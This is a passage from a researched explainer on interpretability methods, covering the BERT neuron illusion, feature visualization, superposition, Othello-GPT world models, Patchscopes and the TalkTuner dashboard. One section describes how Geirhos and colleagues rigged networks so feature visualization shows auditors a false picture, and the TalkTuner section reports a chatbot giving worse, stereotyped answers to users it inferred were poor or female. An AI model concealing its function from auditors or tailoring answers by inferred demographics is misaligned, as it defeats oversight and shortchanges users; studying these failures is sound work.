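Viégas, Wattenberg and five colleagues at Google ran into this problem with BERT, the language model whose word senses some of them had mapped in 2019. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021), they looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about what a particular song meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In online novels, they were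 about characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists on its own would have seemed to justify a confident label for the neuron.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, they ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a marker token at the start of the text, treating each number as a neuron. They also tried random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all 768.

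Two people judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether these were the top ten for some direction or ten random sentences.

| Set of ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
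| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top sentences for neurons showed patterns far more often than random sentences did, so most of these patterns were real. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns just as often, so a clear pattern is not evidence that training gave a particular neuron a particular function. The pattern also depended on the source of the sentences, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The sample is small and counting distinct patterns took some judgement, but a researcher who used only one source would not have seen this variation.

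### How one direction can look like two concepts

For example, suppose a model represents each sentence as a point on a plane, and ten sentences on each topic lie very close to that topic's position in the table. A sentence's score along a direction is the dot product of its point with that direction.

| Corpus | Topic | Position | Score along (0.6, 0.8) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
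| Questions | Songs | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Questions | Maths | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Questions | Recipes | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (−1, 5) | 3.4 | −3.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | −4.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Census figures | (−2, 2) | 0.4 | −2.8 |

The ten questions that score highest along (0.6, 0.8) are all about songs, and the ten highest-scoring encyclopedia sentences are all about battles. A researcher who had only the questions would call this a song direction, while one who had only the encyclopedia would call it a battle direction. The perpendicular direction gives equally tidy lists, one of recipes and one of census figures. Nothing in the example gives either direction a meaning. The lists are tidy because sentences on the same topic lie close together, and they differ because the two corpora occupy different parts of the plane.

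Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT. A linear classifier could distinguish most of the four sources using only the sentence vectors. Activation strength also differed between sources. In 62 percent of comparisons between two sources, all of the top ten activations from one were higher than any from the other. The weaker source's strongest examples were then only middling for that neuron.

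To test whether the patterns came from clusters of similar sentences, they compared the top sentences for a direction with each sentence's nearest neighbours in the full space. The two groups overlapped more for directions in which people had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the others (0.010). The difference was statistically significant overall, but not in two of the four sources taken separately. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from clusters, but both scores are so low that it seems safer to say only that clusters contribute.

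Their third explanation is human error. One annotator found about three times as many patterns per direction as another, so annotators probably imagined some of the patterns.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions, so outliers can't be the whole cause.

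Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences from each source into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce, but many of the words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "that", which make much duller labels than "song titles".

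### Generated pictures that deceive

Feature visualization builds its image from noise, so it doesn't depend on a corpus. But the search for that image passes through images unlike those the network normally receives, and a unit may behave differently on them.

Geirhos and colleagues, who included Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built small circuits into a network that made feature visualization draw whatever they chose, although the units still responded to photographs as before. In simplified form, such a unit computes

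output = n × (wheel score) + (1 − n) × (flower score)

where n is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. On photographs, the unit detects wheels. The optimization program starts from noise, where n is 0, so it follows the flower score and draws a flower. An auditor who looked only at the generated picture would call the wheel detector a flower detector. Checking which photographs activate the unit would expose the trick.

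This happens only if someone rigs the network, so it matters most to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks and found that their hidden layers processed generated images very differently from photographs. They proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that most pictures of ordinary neurons are wrong. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, passed several tests that didn't involve generated images.

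A network that nobody has tampered with can also produce a muddled picture. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) explain in *TopoAct* that if very different photographs activate the same neuron, a single generated image may mix their colours, scales and parts. Other researchers had dealt with this by generating a separate image for each kind of photograph. Unlike with the rigged flower, a user can at least see from a muddled image that something is wrong.

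### Clusters and distances that come from the map

A map of many activations or features can mislead even if every label on it is correct, because a plane can't preserve all the original distances. For example, the four points (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are all the same distance from one another. On a flat page, the best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. Two pairs of points then look further apart than the others, and which pairs those are depends on the corner where the program puts each point.

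One popular program, t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours together and does not preserve most long distances. The user sets its "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours that count as near. A year before founding PAIR, Wattenberg and Viégas tested the program with Ian Johnson on data whose structure they already knew. Their interactive article, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), lets readers change the settings and see how the map changes.

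With a low perplexity, random points formed distinct clumps. Two clusters with very different spreads came out about the same size, because the program expands dense groups and shrinks sparse ones. A third test used three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this reasonably well when each cluster had 50 points, but at lower settings the clusters looked evenly spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the tested settings worked well. Users therefore can't rely on one good setting, and with real data they don't know the right answer in advance.

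UMAP, the program used to make the activation atlas, has similar limits. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan and colleagues examined sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with about 65,000 features per layer. Two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted how close they were. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where a second kind of map showed many small ones.

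For the second map, the program groups features before drawing anything in two dimensions. It covers the original space with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and joins two nodes only if their balls share a feature. The user still has to accept a radius for the balls. Yan and colleagues show the distortion through examples but don't measure how often it occurs, so a user can't tell from their work what share of neighbours on a UMAP plot to distrust.

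The order of operations also matters for the activation atlas. It flattens activations into two dimensions before averaging them, so an activation misplaced by the flattening can be averaged into the wrong picture. Rathore and colleagues instead form their clusters in the original space.

Such maps can still suggest hypotheses. Bolukbasi and colleagues used UMAP, which showed their four sources of text as separate clusters. They then checked that the separation was real by training their classifier on the original 768 numbers, which UMAP could not have distorted.

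### More features than neurons

The BERT illusion can make a neuron seem to have several meanings when it has none. A polysemantic neuron actually responds to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation for this is superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this under the right conditions. Wattenberg, by then at Harvard, was a co-author, along with Olah and others at Anthropic. Their model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

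h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of constants, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. With five features and two hidden numbers, a model without the ReLU step can keep only the two most important features. The full model also keeps only those two when most features are usually present. When features are rare, it learns to keep more of them by letting their directions overlap.

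Suppose it spreads the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the model computes

Wᵀh = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

Features 2 and 5 seem slightly present. Adding −0.31 to every feature removes these false signals, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model has recovered the right feature at somewhat reduced strength.

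If features 1 and 3 are present together, the same calculation gives (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50), and the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). The output contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input. Overlapping directions are therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. A researcher who examined one of the two hidden numbers would find it polysemantic. If feature 1 points along that axis, the number rises for features 1, 2 and 5, even if they are unrelated.

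Elhage and colleagues proved that superposition can happen, using networks whose true features they knew because they had invented those features. They thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the layer has enough dimensions for both features, but the first neuron still responds to both. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition, and Lecomte reported that polysemanticity can arise incidentally during training. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for superposition on its own.

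### Cammarata's case against the tangle

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on the early circuits research, including the *Zoom In* example of superposition, in which a car feature is spread over dog neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

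Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, the neuron detects one thing, and the researchers who called it polysemantic described it incorrectly.

Cammarata's main evidence is the improved version of InceptionV1, whose last layer is readable. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, and Cammarata thinks the original's architecture made its later layers overflow. Cammarata trained the improved version at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to have more neurons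 that mix unrelated things.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1 (2024)* provides contrary evidence. Sparse autoencoders applied to the early layers of the original network found curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed, filling gaps in the known family. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Both these results and Cammarata's could be right about InceptionV1, since his strongest results concern the last layer rather than the early ones.

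The essay extends the argument to language models. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

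The two figures measure different things. In the older project, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 had to write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations, and it succeeded for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. "One main job, often with related offshoots" is a much looser standard. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as ordinary growth from one idea to a nearby one, but someone who saw only the end result might call it two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one draws such lines and how many weak activations one includes.

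### Replies and further tests

The news article quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of the best models. Hilton's objection would still apply even if every neuron had a clear label, because a list of parts doesn't explain how they combine.

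Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

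Random text is an easy comparison. One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado, which few random passages mention, so passages about Utah would better show whether the description is too broad. In a harder test in the same paper, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

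In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models. In each of the four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The higher count makes a full account of one prediction harder to write, but it is weak evidence about whether each neuron has a clear meaning, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 percent estimate.

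A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron does to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active on a question about password cracking and on another about the Gospels. On both, it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1 percent of the time or less, though it could serve different purposes in different texts.

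Shone and Dunlap count the BERT illusion among the findings that led researchers from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A warning from visualization researchers thus became part of the case for a central tool of circuits research. But the two studies use "neuron" for different things. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single entries in the vector that BERT passes from layer to layer, while Tigges and colleagues examined units inside the MLP layers, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. The vector's entries have no such function to set them apart, which may be why random directions did as well as "neurons" in BERT.

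Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a division along the same line, with compression like superposition in the running vector but not in the MLP neurons. This would fit most of these results. It also fits what Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do. But a sparse description can still be hard to read, and nobody has settled how much of a large model's computation the clear neurons explain. Cammarata has made a strong case that the field's most famous examples were poor evidence for superposition, but a weaker case that language models are already clean.

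### Testing a label

The simplest check, from the BERT study, is to look at a unit's strongest examples in several different datasets. The datasets need to differ in kind, because a second sample of Quora questions would only have confirmed the song label. Luger and colleagues similarly found attention heads with additional roles by using a broad collection of text. To judge Goodfire's results, testingthewaters asks for stranger material, including gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get round its safety training. Unexpected behaviour is most likely on those inputs.

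The same check needs a baseline, because if a method finds equally good patterns where there should be none, its patterns don't support the label. Méloux and colleagues take the title of their paper from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The random directions in BERT served as the same kind of baseline as the salmon.

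A researcher should also look beyond the strongest examples. The top ten Quora questions are 0.006 percent of the 164,246 in the dataset. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the top 3 percent of the Quora questions would be nearly 5,000 sentences. Sampling at several strengths shows whether a label such as "song titles" still fits the thousandth example. The researcher should examine negative activations too, because the "John" neuron promotes the name only when its activation is negative.

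Neither check shows that the network uses the neuron. Testing that requires an intervention. If the "John" label is right, switching the neuron off should make "John" less likely in answers about both the password program and the Gospel, and should have a larger effect than switching off a random neuron of similar strength.

Interventions can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a direction in activation space can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway, making the direction look important when it isn't. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion also covers good explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

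The size of the change matters as well. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. A researcher who tried only one strength would have found one clear effect and given the vector an incomplete label. Testing several strengths, including those the model produces on ordinary text, would have revealed the other three tasks.

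## Showing people what a language model represents about the world and about them

A label for one neuron or direction covers only a small part of what a language model might encode. Wattenberg, Viégas and their students at Harvard studied whether a model represents a whole situation, such as the discs on a game board or the kind of person using it. If it does, an interface could show that information to users.

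### What counts as an internal model

An **internal model** is information in a network's activations that a researcher can read out by a simple method and alter to change the network's behaviour in a way consistent with the new information.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, express the first condition as an equation. A situation w, such as a game in progress, produces data through some process α, such as writing down the moves. The network's early layers f turn the data into activations, and a simple function g, such as a linear probe, reads a property m from them:

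g(f(α(w))) = m(w)

In practice the two sides only have to match approximately. The function g has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the board from the list of moves by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network.

Even with a simple g, the equation allows trivial cases. In the board game Othello, nearly every occupied square is one where somebody has played, so the occupied squares can be read from the list of moves. Finding them in the activations doesn't show that the network computed anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. This also excludes less obvious cases, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear patterns for things like countries and their capitals.

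The second condition is needed because a learned model might also have no effect on the output, like the activation in the toy network whose output weight was zero. But it isn't enough without the first, because a large random change to the activations will alter almost any output. Unless researchers can read the information, they can't say in advance which new output would confirm their account.

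Good performance doesn't establish an internal model either. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table.

### Othello-GPT: a board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested for an internal model using the board game Othello, where they knew the right answer. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may therefore change colour many times.

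"Emergent World Representations" describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 percent.

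They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the error rates in the best layer for each case.

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time, so even the random network passes on some information about the moves. The two-layer probe is more flexible than the linear one but did hardly better on the random network, so its flexibility can't explain the drop in error to 1.7 percent.

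To test the second condition, the researchers changed the board that the probe read from the activations. Suppose a row contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white discs. If the black disc were white, this row would no longer make the move legal. The researchers used gradients to adjust the activations until the probe classified the disc as white. They repeated this in each later layer, which would otherwise use unaltered information and partly undo the change.

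If the altered board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted both the illegal ones and the legal ones it had missed. Over 1,000 cases, they found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that could not arise in any legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are the better evidence because they cannot have appeared in the network's training data.

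The same intervention can explain a single prediction. The researchers applied it to each square in turn, measured how much the probability of a chosen move fell, and coloured the board accordingly. For the network trained on random legal games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe these maps as a generalization of TCAV, the method based on concept vectors, that uses an actual change to the activations instead of a derivative.

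### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simpler form than the linear probe's poor results had suggested. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that player changes from move to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 percent of the time, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75 percent.

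A short calculation shows why the choice of categories matters so much. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when r and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe computes

ar + bt + k

and should give a positive number for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), give a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2k. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and k works. A two-layer probe can combine r and t in other ways, which is how the original team recovered the colours.

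The right categories also made it simpler to change the board. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, without a gradient search, and the network made 0.10 errors on average. When they added the "empty" vector to erase a disc, it made 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

The network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, especially towards the end. Altering the board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find a legal move when few empty squares remain. Attribution graphs showed a similar mixture in the Dallas example, with both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut.

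In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other models. They trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Othello is an unusually favourable case because a program can compute the true board after every move. Even so, researchers first looked for the colour of each disc, when the network represented whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nobody has a complete list of what a model might represent about a conversation, and researchers would find it much harder to notice there that they were using the wrong categories.

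### Turning a hidden state into words

Researchers can avoid choosing categories in advance by using the language model's own ability to write. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for doing this. Lucas Dixon, one of PAIR's leads, was a co-author.

The method moves a hidden state, meaning the vector for one token at one layer, from one prompt into another:

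1. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and copies the hidden state of the last token at some layer.
2. The researcher writes a target prompt that invites a description. It gives a few names, each followed by a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. While the model processes the target prompt, the program replaces the hidden state of "x" with the copied one.
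4. The model continues the text and describes whatever the copied state represents to it.

In the last step, the model's input doesn't include the source prompt, so any information from that prompt must come through the copied state. The table summarizes the descriptions that Vicuna 13B, an open model, wrote for "Diana, Princess of Wales".

| Layer of the copied state | What the model described |
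|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates |

In the first layers, the state for "Wales" represents the country. By layer 6, the model has combined it with the earlier words. A probe with a fixed list of answers could have shown this only if someone had thought to include "a title held by queens".

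Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the method with trained probes on 12 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. Although the method used no training data, it was significantly more accurate than the probes on six kinds and clearly worse on only one. For chief executives, it was right 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the probe.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the new method. Most companies have different chief executives, so a probe's training data would seldom have included the right name. The researchers also counted the new method as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of layer in the target prompt. A better comparison is the task of identifying whether a substance is a solid, liquid or gas, because a probe can easily learn the possible answers. The new method still scored higher on that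 task, with 91.9 percent to the probe's 73.8 percent.

A description may also include information that the copied state did not contain. Once the state has identified Diana, the layers after the replacement could supply her dates from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore say only that the later computation can decode the information from the state.

The researchers also tested whether moving an internal state could correct the model's behaviour, using 46 questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model could answer each step separately but got only 19.57 percent of the combined questions right. Moving the state for the first answer to the place where the second step needed it raised this to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure counts a question as correct if the move worked for any pair of layers, and the researchers knew in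 advance how each question divided into steps. The result shows that the model often contained the right information, but it doesn't provide a ready method for fixing wrong answers.

### TalkTuner and the user model

In 2023 Viégas tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, Weaver reports. Portuguese grammar revealed this assumption, which an English answer could have hidden. When she suggested a dress, ChatGPT agreed and switched to feminine forms. Viégas and Wattenberg wondered whether the chatbot had an internal model of gender, and what else it might be inferring.

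That November, Viégas argued in a talk that chatbots need dashboards. She compared chatbots to the first steam locomotives, which had controls for moving and stopping but no water gauges, and sometimes exploded. According to Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence*, she imagined a display that would show what a chatbot assumes about its user and warn when the chatbot switches from fact to fiction.

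*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), with Wattenberg and Viégas as senior authors, presents TalkTuner, a prototype that displays a chatbot's **user model**, meaning what its activations encode about the person it is talking to. Chen and colleagues point out that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer, so asking the chatbot directly, though easier, would be unreliable.

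The researchers chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the user attributes to study. To train probes, they needed conversations with people whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations in which an imagined user had a given attribute. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text, matching the assigned gender 93 percent of the time and the assigned age group 88 percent.

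For each conversation, the program adds a line in which the chatbot begins to state its view of the user's age, or another attribute, and stops before the answer. The probe reads the 5,120 activations of the last token and turns them into a percentage:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the probe's list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, x = (1, −2), and the probe for "older adult" has θ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 27 percent.

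To change the user model, the program adds a vector to the activations:

x′ = x + Nv

In the example, adding 3 times (0.6, 0.8) to the activations gives (2.8, 0.4). The product rises to 2, which raises the probe's estimate to 88 percent. The estimate was bound to rise, because the researcher moved the activations in the direction the probe measures. Only a change in the chatbot's answers would show that it uses the information.

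Chen and colleagues got better control with a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message without the added line. They applied the vectors from these probes in ten middle layers of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question, for instance one for a man and one for a woman, and asked GPT-4 to identify which was which.

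| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of the control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers GPT-4 matched after control | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The second row helps answer a possible objection to the first, that a line about the user's age might prompt the chatbot to infer an age it otherwise wouldn't. The control probes avoid that line and are almost as accurate, so most of the information was present without it. Accuracy also generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes were not just picking up words from the raw text. The results in the third row meet the second condition for an internal model, because guessing would have matched only about half the answers.

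Some effects were disturbing. When asked how to travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that another user would get a different one.

### What 19 people did with the dashboard

TalkTuner places the four estimates beside an ordinary chat window. Each begins as "unknown" and changes with the conversation. A user can pin an estimate, for instance by setting "male" to 100 percent, and have the chatbot answer again.

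Nineteen people used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most came from science or technology, and nine had doctorates. They worked with a plain chatbot, a version that displayed estimates of the user's traits, and a version that also let them change the estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78 percent of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women.

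These figures combine two possible errors. The chatbot may represent the user incorrectly, or the probe may misread that representation. One man saw that the dashboard classified him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The classification was wrong about him but apparently matched the chatbot's representation of him, which matters more for a tool meant to explain the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

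Seven participants mentioned a greater sense of transparency. On average, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and received an eight-day plan. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

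TalkTuner's effect on trust depended on what people found. Ten participants said their trust depended on the user model's accuracy, and they trusted the chatbot more when the model described them correctly. Others trusted it less after discovering stereotypes. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that gave a better answer didn't match her own profile. A display succeeds if it lowers trust for a good reason, so an average trust score would be a poor measure of TalkTuner's success.

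Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, some because companies could use the guesses for advertising. The chatbot makes these guesses whether or not a dashboard displays them, and one participant preferred being able to see and adjust the user model to having it stay invisible. But a company could also use the same probes to compile a table of its customers' ages and incomes. Weaver cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that estimates how much a buyer is ready to spend.

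### Previewing a chatbot's personality

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab applied a similar idea to help people who design their own chatbots. A designer writes a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins, and often learns only later how the chatbot behaves. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a display that predicts the chatbot's personality from the model's activations. Designers see the prediction before the first conversation so that they can correct a prompt before it does harm. The researchers presented the display at a user interface conference in July 2026, and Pataranutaporn compares it to a brain scan in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026).

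For each trait, such as empathy, the team had a small Llama model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, one set warm and one detached. They subtracted the average activations of the detached answers from those of the warm ones to get a **persona vector**. The score for a new system prompt is the length of its activations a along that vector b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

If b = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The program rescales the scores and draws them as a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

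To check the display's scores, the researchers generated prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained a little over half for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily, and only 34 percent for hallucination, one of the safety problems a designer would most want to catch.

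Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. After making their predictions, 42 of them saw the display. The group's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. People expected more honesty and encouragement, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge the chatbots they design. But the experiment compared people's predictions with the scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour, so when the two differ, either the person or the score may be wrong. The size of a difference also depends on how the team rescaled both numbers, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated people's errors. People's expectations were still informative, since on every trait, the chatbots expected to show more of it tended to score higher.

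Participants found the display helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7, but it had no measurable effect on their designs. Those with the display tried about as many prompts as those without it (1.64 and 1.58 on average), designed similar personalities, and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. The only significant difference was in trust, which averaged 5.60 with the display and 5.13 without it.

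That result is weak. The increase in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups. The trust comparison was also one of ten from the questionnaires. If the ten were independent and the display had no effect, at least one would reach significance about 40 percent of the time. If the display did raise trust without helping people predict or improve their chatbots, that would be concerning.

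### Explaining the explanations with ELIA

ELIA, the web application by Eidt and Feldhus, shows three views of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and uses a second model to explain each view in ordinary language. The first view is a heatmap of attribution from input words to output words. The second compares a prompt's activations with averages for different tasks, such as translation or naming capitals. The third is a simplified form of circuit tracing. The second model can process images, and it receives each chart along with a summary of the data.

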